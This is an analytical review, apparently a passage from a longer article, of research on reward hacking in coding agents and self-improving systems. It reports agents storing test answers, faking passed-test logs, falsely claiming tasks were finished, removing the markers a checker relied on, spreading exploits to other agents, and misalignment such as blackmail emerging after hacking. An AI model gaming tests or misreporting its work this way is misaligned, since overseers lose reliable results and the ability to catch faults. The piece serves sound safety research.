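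The experiments tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent with several other models. They compared three search procedures for choosing which versions to develop further, including one based on Karpathy's *autoresearch*. Almost all visible scores were close to perfect. Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores under all three procedures, and no procedure gave the smallest gap for every agent.

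Longer tasks had larger gaps. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap (the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed) grew by about 27 points. The worst gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines. Length is only a rough guide, however, because the fit had an R² of 0.21, so most of the variation came from something else.

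One run closely matches the rare-exploit example. The task was to write a compiler, and the search had already produced a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then found a 2,900-line program that stored answers to the visible tests. The search selected this program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. This did not require anyone to train the agent to cheat, although reinforcement learning could have made such a shortcut more common.

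Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate pieces of code for separate features, and the pieces didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, which seems too broad, since some of it must come from agents that tried to build a working program and failed. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap reflects lack of ability.

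That finding shouldn't reassure anyone about stronger agents. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) agree that most known reward hacking has been benign, but they prove that under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective becomes catastrophic because the agent is extraordinarily competent. *SpecBench* can't test for this because it measures whether programs work.

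### Asking agents to review their own work

An earlier paper by the same team, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, followed three models through 100 steps of improving code. In 43 tasks, the models tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a full model with it. In another ten tasks, the models tried to improve algorithms, with some test cases visible and the rest hidden. A result counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't.

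By this count, 73.8% of the graphics results and 46.8% of the algorithm results were reward hacking. In the graphics tasks, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. The rates probably overstate cheating, because a real speedup in a program may not speed up a training run that spends most of its time elsewhere.

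The team also tried having the agent check itself. At certain steps, the model reviewed the history of its changes and scores to judge whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it judged that it was, a warning went into its later instructions, but the score it was optimizing stayed the same. The table gives the share of results that counted as reward hacking.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Graphics tasks | Algorithm tasks |
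|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped, but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't. There is no obvious reason for this difference, so the improvement may well be luck. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, since a sudden gain is a reason to suspect an exploit. But it cut the rate by 19 points in the graphics tasks and raised it by 21 points in the algorithm tasks. A developer couldn't rely on either version without testing it on the task at hand.

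### Do better tests close the gap?

Poor visible tests explain only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, like the ones they had kept hidden. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task, but it grew by 25 points in the compiler task and hardly moved in several others. The added tests helped when the agent could do the work but had no signal that it should, and not when it lacked the ability.

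Good tests can also miss a whole category of requirement. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision, guided by a respected suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed the entire suite but only 83.3% of *SpecBench*'s hidden tests. In almost all the failures, it compiled an invalid program that it should have rejected. The suite contained only valid programs, so it did not test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

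*The Verification Horizon* explains in general terms why this is difficult. A good scorer has to be practical to use at scale, faithful to what people want, and robust against an agent trying to raise the score. Tests scale well and are fairly robust, but they capture little of the intent. Model judges scale well and capture more of it, but agents can exploit them. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them.

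The Qwen team saw this in its own attempts. Some of its automatically collected coding tasks had tests that passed only if the output contained a spelling mistake, so a correct program would fail. When a model judged web pages from code and screenshots, the agent learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that operated the pages in a browser avoided this. For large programs, the team used an evaluator agent, which sometimes fixed bugs before grading the work or made excuses for failed tests. After the team rewrote its instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. With still more detailed instructions, the rate fell to 59.6%.

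Their largest improvement did not change the tests. During reinforcement learning, a monitor reviewed how the agent had reached its answer and reduced the reward if, for example, it had looked up the published fix. On three sets of software repairs, the share of runs that passed the tests using such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor.

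These numbers may be too favourable, because the monitor that shaped the training also decided which runs counted as clean. An agent that learned a shortcut the monitor didn't recognise would have improved the result. The team tried to address this by having another agent search for new shortcuts during training and updating the monitor. Their conclusion that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve is too strong as a universal claim, since some goals can be checked completely. If the task is to find the factors of a number, for example, multiplying them together shows whether the answer is right. But the conclusion is a reasonable working assumption for software, where nobody writes down everything a program should do.

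Better protection for the scorer can still help a lot. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) is a benchmark of very long programming tasks. On 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, at least one agent attempted an exploit, but no agent earned any reward from one. Agents still had an incentive to try, because an attempted exploit took 5% to 45% as much text as honest work.

Hidden tests are informative in *SpecBench* because the search does not select for scores on them. But if a developer runs many agents and keeps the one with the best hidden score, that score becomes part of R, and the selection starts to favour agents that score well because of errors in the hidden tests.

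## How reinforcement learning strengthens and spreads reward hacking

A search that returns an exploit spoils only that result, but reinforcement learning can train the exploit into the model, so that it also affects later attempts and other tasks.

### From a rare exploit to a habit

During training, a coding agent typically makes several attempts at each task. The scorer gives each attempt a reward, say 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and an update to the weights makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains an exploit. If the developers run 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, they will collect about 16 exploits, and a scorer that checks only whether the tests passed will reward them like real solutions. The update strengthens everything that led to the pass, including the exploit and more general steps, such as looking for a way to satisfy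 the tests without solving the problem. These general steps can carry over to tasks where the original exploit wouldn't work.

The strength of the update depends on the other attempts at the same task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, takes an attempt's reward, subtracts the average reward for all attempts at that task and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If a share m of the attempts pass, each passing attempt gets a value of √((1 − m)/m). A larger value pushes the model more strongly towards repeating the attempt. The table shows this value for a single successful exploit among 16 attempts.

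| Result of the 15 honest attempts | Push towards the exploit |
|---|---|
| All fail | 3.87 |
| 7 pass | 1.00 |
| 14 pass | 0.26 |
| All pass | 0 |

The update reinforces the exploit 15 times more strongly on a task that no honest attempt solved than on one that nearly all of them solved. It reinforces only the exploit on the harder task, but on the easier one it reinforces each of the 14 honest solutions as strongly as the exploit, so it mostly favours honest work there.

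An impossible task does little harm as long as every attempt fails, because the attempts all get the same reward and the method learns from differences in reward. Once one attempt succeeds through a workaround, training starts to reinforce that workaround. Developers can create such tasks by accident, as the Qwen team did with the tests that required a spelling mistake.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, built a whole training set this way by making the tests wrong in 103 programming problems. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on these problems with a prompt that hinted at some exploits. In the runs that learned to hack, the hacking rate reached about 100% by the end of training, which lasted only 24 updates. At that point, all attempts at a task earn the same reward and the model stops changing, as in the last row of the table, so the reward does nothing to reduce the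 hacking.

### What else changes in a model that learns to hack

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) examined the side effects of learning to reward hack. The researchers told a model about several exploits, either in its prompt or by training it further on synthetic documents, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. As Jose and Stastny summarise the results, the model learned to hack and also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow fault produces much broader misbehaviour.

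Anthropic also tried to repair the model by training it on human feedback. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that this removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the repair had worked.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with their altered problems. They tested the trained models in invented situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague to gain influence. Their misalignment score, an average of ten measures, rose as the models learned to hack and ended between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to hack, which suggests that hacking caused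 it, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Learning to cheat on tests can make a model more willing to blackmail someone. One explanation is that the model has read a lot of text in which cheating goes with other bad conduct, so an update that strengthens one also strengthens the other. Jose and Stastny tested this idea with a harmless association. They trained a model on about 19,000 synthetic documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and then taught it to hack. The model gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. Models that only read the documents or only learned to hack didn't change in this way. So what a model has learned about hackers can affect what else it learns from hacking.

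### Permission and prohibition during training

If the association causes the damage, developers might break it by telling the model during training that hacking is allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* includes the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learns to hack, but hacking now complies with its instructions, so training no longer rewards it for defying them.

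Of the remedies Anthropic tested, this one most reliably prevented the wider misalignment. It also worked for Jose and Stastny, whose inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. However, they point out that a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit. The two replications used different models and training tasks, and nobody has established which difference matters. Rogero notes that why the method works is poorly understood, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only alongside other defences.

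A permission prompt also doesn't teach the model to stop hacking. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with such prompts hacked in an average of 23% to 45% of coding tasks, depending on the test-time instructions, and in 39% under instructions against hacking. Results varied a lot between runs, but these averages are far from zero. Adding a separate term to the training objective nearly eliminated hacking under all the instructions tested, while keeping most of the improvement in coding. This is better for a research agent, because a result obtained by hacking is useless even if the agent otherwise behaves well.

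Giving a model permission to reward hack in advance may not prevent misalignment at all. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking and defended it when challenged. But after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, worse than every run without the documents. A developer who had only asked the model about its views would have expected it to do better than those runs.

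Forbidding hacks does not reliably prevent them. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on programming-contest tasks with a scorer the models could fool. The prompt described three exploits and framed them in one of five ways, from a request to use them to a ban. Under a ban, hacking appeared later and was less common, but still appeared in all four models. The ban also affected how the models described their work. They often left the exploit out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate. One model described its exploit as a measure to prevent reward hacking, although it could identify the same code as a hack when asked.

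Training rewarded what the ban prohibited, and only the reward changed the weights. A developer who can't repair the scorer might therefore choose to permit reward hacking rather than ban it, because the model would then have less to hide. That seems right as a temporary measure, but repairing the scorer is better than either.

### How closely the experiments resemble ordinary training

In all these studies, the researchers taught the model about the exploits, so it could skip most of the search for them. The usual objection is that a model in ordinary training would have to discover them itself. Hu and colleagues reply that coding models probably know them already, because their training data includes documentation about testing tools. In their second set of experiments, they put this knowledge in synthetic documents and did not mention hacking in the prompt, and all four models still learned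 to hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that large-scale studies do not establish how much of the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already latent in the model.

A bigger difference is that every problem in Jose and Stastny's training set was broken, whereas a company's training set contains many tasks that the model can solve honestly. Those tasks reward honest work and should slow the growth of hacking. But a mixture of broken and solvable tasks can also teach a model to work honestly when it can and cheat when it is stuck, because training never penalizes that combination. Such a model would behave well on most tests but cheat on the hardest ones.

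Some evidence comes from more ordinary training. Rogero cites the Qwen team's comparison of training with and without a block on known hacks. He also cites a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 model increasingly favoured satisfying the grader over following people's instructions as training went on. He calls the basic claim, that successful cheating in training reinforces cheating, "almost tautologically true". It is harder to determine how much cheating a given training set contains, and developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to work that out.

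### How hacking passes from one agent to another

Hu and colleagues then tested whether a model that had learned to hack could spread the behavior to agents that hadn't. Two of their trained models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 3 12B, each supplied programs that had passed the faulty scorer. Another agent used these programs as examples while working on a different task. This agent's weights did not change, so any hacking came from the examples.

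The researchers counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained one of the known exploits, passed the faulty scorer and failed a stricter one. The table gives the share of programs that met all three conditions when the agent saw ten examples.

| Agent that saw the examples | Examples from Qwen | Examples from Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
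| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Small, weak models could induce hacking in much stronger ones. Qwen's exploit spread more easily, probably because it looked like ordinary supporting code for the tests, while Gemma's looked out of place. A low hacking rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is trustworthy, since some of the weaker agents may have failed to understand or reproduce the exploit. GPT-5.5 is capable enough to do both, so its low rate is more encouraging.

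GPT-5.5 did worse, however, in another test, where an agent whose first program failed could see the error messages and try again. Given ten examples from Qwen, it hacked in 24.9% of the cases where its first program had failed. Anyone who examined only its first attempts would have missed this.

The researchers also built chains, in which each agent learned from the programs of the one before it and only the first agent saw the source's work. Their theory gives a condition for hacking to grow along a chain. Let x be the share of hacks among the passing programs, and assume x is small. An agent that sees k programs sees a hack with probability of about kx. If it copies the hack with probability θ, and solves tasks honestly with probability u when it sees no hacks, the share of hacks among its own passing programs is about (kθ/u)x. Hacking therefore grows if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if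 it is below 1.

Suppose an agent sees five programs and copies a hack 8% of the time. If it solves 80% of tasks honestly, kθ/u is 0.5, and the share of hacks halves at each step. If it solves only 20%, kθ/u is 2, and the share doubles. Hacking spreads more easily when tasks are difficult because there are few honest successes to compete with it, much as in training.

The experiments broadly agreed. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions usually diluted the hacks. On tasks that an agent solved honestly at most half the time, hacking persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro it grew substantially after the original source of the hacks was gone. The agents had added comments justifying the exploit, which became more persuasive along the chain. When Llama 3.3 70B learned from ten of Gemini's sixth-step programs and could retry after failures, it hacked 38.1% of the time, compared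 with 0.0% when learning from Gemma's original programs.

Hacking also spread through plans written in ordinary language. When the Qwen model that had learned to hack planned the work for other models and revised its plan after each failure, the share of problems with a confirmed hack ranged from 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 40.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. When an untrained copy of Qwen did the planning, the share was 1% or less. A model that assigned tasks to a team also often favoured the hacking agent, because that agent had a good record of passing tests.

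Asking agents to review their own code reduced hacking in every case, though most still hacked sometimes. A separate reviewer blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the program had passed the original tests, so it would make sense to hide that result from them.

These experiments used code that passed a scorer with known holes, so the percentages don't describe ordinary teams of agents. But the experiments show that a developer can't judge an agent's behaviour by its training alone, because the agent may pick up a hack from another agent's work.

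### How often agents cheat, and on which tasks

A model receives no reward for its score on tasks run by METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently, so cheating there probably reflects a habit from training. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one of those tasks it cheated every time. People who had tried METR's tasks had money at stake, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

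METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could read the entire scoring function, the tasks were harder or the harness was different, but METR didn't separate these causes. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain much of the cheating. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 planned to hack in 80% of 20 runs with the original instructions, and at the same rate when METR added a request not to cheat. The rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only the intended methods, but with 20 runs the difference could easily be chance.

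More recent measurements cover a wide range of tasks. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions on hard tasks, and *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports how often successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds figures for two particularly difficult cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to recreate complex programs without seeing their source code, and in the other, GPT-5.5 was given an impossible programming task.

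*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested newer Claude models in situations that deliberately offered a shortcut.

| Models and tasks | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies' internal models, METR's hardest tasks | Successful runs that involved cheating | 16% |
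| Claude Opus 4.6, recreating programs | Attempts to hack | About 80% |
| GPT-5.5, an impossible task | False claims to have finished | 29% |
| 22 models, cybersecurity tasks | Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, planted shortcuts | Runs with cheating | About 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, planted shortcuts | Runs with cheating | About 10% |

Averaging these figures or reading them as a trend would be a mistake, partly because they measure different things. In the cybersecurity study, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheated passes therefore made up about 15% of all runs and 37.1% of passes, and either number could be reported as the cheating rate.

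Task difficulty probably explains more of the variation in cheating rates than anything else. Companies report much lower rates in their own documents, and 80,000 Hours attributes the gap to very hard or impossible tasks, on which cheating becomes much more common. One analysis cited by Rogero examined transcripts of real coding sessions, which contain many easier requests, and classed nearly 2% as severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight. Capability alone doesn't predict the rate well. The two models before GPT-5.5 made false claims in 7% and 10% of samples on the impossible task, but Rogero finds that studies disagree about whether stronger models generally cheat more.

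Stricter instructions also cut the cheating rate in Kouremetis's study from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under them. Cybersecurity tasks may be a special case, since they involve breaking into things and the boundary between a solution and a cheat is less obvious.

Cheating can make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

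The newest models may cheat less. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Peralice's tentative results also show almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most of the test situations. But in one situation where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. When peralice first read the runs marked as cheating, the model's account of what it had done was so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. Comparing the account with the code showed that the account was false.

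## How self-improving agents keep and pass on unwanted edits

Reinforcement learning stores a habit in a model's weights, but a self-improving agent can store one in its own code without changing the weights. Every later version that starts from that code inherits the habit. The best-documented example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, built with researchers at the University of British Columbia.

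### The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used test results instead.

The system keeps an archive of agents. The archive starts with one simple agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. It uses the parent's logs from a coding benchmark to propose one new feature, and the parent writes that feature into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts a set of coding tasks. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Low scorers stay too, because a poor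 version may lead to a good one later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to replace short passages instead of whole files, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. The underlying model didn't change during a run, and the agents couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents.

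Much of the SWE-bench gain remained when the model was changed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The Polyglot gain mostly disappeared. The evolved agent beat the original by 16.5 points with the model it had evolved on, but by only 1.3 and 1.2 points with two others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the SWE-bench results support this much better than the Polyglot results do. Some of the edits that raised the Polyglot score probably suited one model and gave others little help.

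### Faked test results and missing markers

When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one published example, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary for general readers, adds that the fake log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent treated its code as tested.

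Sakana AI counts this as hacking the reward function. That seems doubtful, because the score came from SWE-bench's own tests, and an invented log couldn't change their results. The log misled the agent itself.

The researchers then asked the system to fix the problem. They added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2. A perfect score required using tools throughout and never faking a tool call. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the code that checked for them.

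One agent from the 150 rounds scored 1.67 with a genuine but partial solution, which included deleting invented tool results from the model's output. Another reached 2.0 after only two rewrites by removing the markers the checker looked for, without solving the problem. The edit looked like a tidier way of storing the log, so a reader couldn't tell from the code alone whether the agent had meant to defeat the check.

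Such hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking code. Hiding the code helped, but one agent still removed the markers that the check relied on. The researchers caught the edit because the archive records every change, but this works only if somebody reads the record. A loop that returned its highest scorer would have returned the agent that removed the markers instead of the one with the real improvement.

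### Why selection doesn't remove bad edits

A single rewrite can contain many edits, but selection accepts or rejects the whole agent. If one edit adds a useful tool and another drops failed tasks from a log, the agent may score better overall and keep both. Each later version starts from its parent's complete code, so the bad edit stays until a later rewrite happens to undo it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the task in each round is to add a new feature, so the agent has little reason to remove earlier bad edits.

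The same thing happens to ordinary mistakes. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods of evolving a harness. All sixteen evolved agents could solve some tasks that the originals couldn't, but had lost the ability to solve others. One agent's reliability rose by 5.2 points even though it had lost ten tasks. A selection rule based only on the average would accept that agent without detecting the losses.

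An edit that inflates the score can also gain more descendants. HyperAgents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses a similar rule for choosing parents, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give in *Hyperagents*. An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is its score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is its number of working children. A childless agent whose score equals m has a weight of 0.50. Suppose a false record lifts its score by 0.1 and m stays the same. Its weight is now 0.73. Its first child cuts that to 0.37, but the child inherits the false record and starts with a weight of 0.73 itself, so together they have 1.10. The rule stops any one agent from dominating, but it doesn't limit an edit that a whole family of agents shares.

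HyperAgents also lets edits affect more, because it puts the procedure for proposing changes in the same editable program as the code that solves tasks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that procedure is fixed. After evolving agents to review papers and design rewards for robots, the researchers moved them to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Transferring only the improvement procedure led to a gain of 0.62 (on a scale from 0 to 1) within 50 rounds, while transferring only the task-solving code led to a gain of 0.10. The procedure had acquired a persistent memory and a way of tracking results, both useful in any subject. An unwanted edit to the procedure could carry over to new tasks in the same way, because it would influence every later rewrite.

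The researchers did not let the agents change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. They acknowledge that agents could still game the training score. In a side experiment, they let the system rewrite that rule, and it averaged 0.491 on the test tasks, compared with 0.532 with the handwritten rule. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gives developers no reason to let the system rewrite the rule.

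A protected evaluator still favours bad edits if the agent is fitted to the tasks used to decide whether to accept it. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes harnesses, evolved to repair security bugs, that treated every task as if it contained one particular kind of bug. They passed because they were scored on the tasks they had adapted to. The Darwin Gödel Machine is exposed to the same problem. According to the prompt reprinted in *Hyperagents*, the model proposing a new feature could read SWE-bench's private tests, which the agent never saw while solving a task. The model was prompted to propose general improvements, but the resulting agent was scored on the same benchmark.

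### What counts as tampering in the audit

Sakana AI writes that its reviews of the changes showed "modifications focused solely on improving coding capabilities". The latest version of the research paper uses "primarily" instead of "solely" and reports no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. However, Wang and colleagues flagged 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations in their September 2026 audit of harness tampering.

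These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if it breaks an obligation, whatever the model intended. The audit records which part of the loop an edit affects and which of seven obligations it breaks. The table lists the obligations with an invented example of each.

| Obligation | What must hold | An edit that would break it |
|---|---|---|
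| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the conclusion | Judging speed on inputs too small to show a difference |
| Representational fidelity | The record matches the event | Saving a perfect score in place of the real one |
| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the required procedure | Skipping a check before accepting a new version |
| Access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | Reading held-out answers |
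| Protected artifacts | Protected files keep their contents | Rewriting a test that should stay fixed |
| Provenance | Each item has the right source | Crediting one version with another's result |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Leaving crashed tasks out of an average |

An auditor should be able to decide each of these by comparing the code before and after the change, without knowing whether the agent gained from it. A careless programmer could leave crashed tasks out of an average while trying to make the results easier to read. The auditor would count that edit as tampering, even though a reviewer looking for malice could truthfully say that its only purpose was to improve the agent.

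### How good the auditor was

Recorded changes to real agents don't come with labels showing which edits break an obligation, so Wang and colleagues planted edits of known status. They took changes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and AFlow, a system that searches for better sequences of model calls, and had GPT 5.6 Sol add one to five pairs of edits to each change. Each pair contained an edit that broke an obligation and a harmless edit in the same place with the same apparent purpose, so an auditor couldn't succeed just by recognising the style of the planted code.

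The harder of two tests gave the auditor the whole change and asked it to find the lines with tampering.

| Auditor | Tampering edits found | Harmless edits wrongly flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
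| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |

The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering by flagging nearly everything. Wang and colleagues chose Luna to audit the real systems because it was almost as good as the best models at a small fraction of the cost.

Luna was much worse at explaining tampering edits than at finding them. It found 74.9% of the edits, but it both found the edit and named the right part of the loop for only 40.2%, which is about half of those it found. It both found the edit and named the right obligation for 46.0%. The audit's breakdowns by category are therefore less reliable than its totals.

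### What it found in real systems

The audit covered the three systems that supplied the test edits, along with ScientistOne and ADAS, in which a fixed agent designs other agents.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
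| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of each system's best agent to see whether selection had removed the flagged edits. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran for 80 to 100 iterations, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still active in the final agent. Systems that ran for 20 iterations or fewer accumulated few flagged edits, and some of AFlow's final agents had none.

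An edit that lasts for 80 iterations may have been through fewer than 80 rewrites, because the archive branches and only some of its agents are ancestors of the winner. But the comparison still shows that a good final score is no evidence that the early mistakes are gone. A developer who inspects only the most recent change would miss them.

Luna classed 59% of the findings for HyperAgents as changes to evaluation. If Luna labelled them correctly, many of these findings probably concern evaluation code that the agents wrote themselves, since they could not edit the official evaluator. This code included a tool for tracking scores and another for detecting when a paper reviewer accepted almost everything. Errors in it could mislead later versions without altering the official score.

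### How many findings could be false alarms

Luna can flag clean iterations more often than its 6.3% false-alarm rate suggests, because an iteration can contain many edits and counts as tampered if Luna flags anything in it. If the errors are independent, the chance of flagging a clean iteration with k edits is 1 − 0.937^k, which is 28% for five edits.

Missed bad edits also matter. The table shows what share of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations would have to be tampered with to produce the reported 63.1%, assuming that each tampered iteration contains exactly one bad edit and that Luna's error rates are the same on real changes.

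| Edits per iteration | Clean iterations wrongly flagged | Implied share with real tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 83% |
| 5 | 28% | 67% |
| 10 | 48% | 40% |
| 15 | 62% | 3% |

With five edits per iteration, false alarms and misses roughly cancel out, but with fifteen edits, false alarms alone could explain almost the entire result. The reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many edits a typical iteration contains and how Luna treats harmless ones.

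Luna probably flags ordinary edits less often than 6.3% of the time, because the harmless edits in the test were unusually suspicious. Each sat where a tampering edit could go and served the same apparent purpose. Most real edits aren't like that. A better file viewer, for example, has nothing to do with scores or records. Luna's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, since the same model reads all the edits in a change together. If its mistakes cluster in a few iterations, it flags fewer clean iterations than it would if they were independent.

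The AFlow results support this. Luna flagged 18.3% of AFlow's iterations, well below the 28% that false alarms alone would produce if each iteration contained five edits. Either AFlow's iterations typically contain three edits or fewer, or Luna is more accurate on ordinary edits than on the test edits, or both. We can infer little from either explanation about the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite a larger body of code.

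The error in the other direction is just as uncertain, because a model wrote the planted tampering on request and real tampering may be easier or harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, which helps, but a random sample of whole iterations labelled by people would give a better estimate.

False alarms also affect the result about persistence. If Luna wrongly flags a harmless edit in the fifth iteration and later agents keep it, the final agent contains an edit counted as a finding that was never a problem. Later agents are likely to keep such an edit because it does no harm.

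The removed markers had already shown that some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes weren't clean, and the audit adds strong evidence of this. But the audit doesn't show that the system cheated in 63.1% of its iterations, or that the rise from 20% to 50% was false. Removing the flagged edits from the final agent and testing it again could show how much they contributed to that rise.

### A lineage in which reward hacking fell

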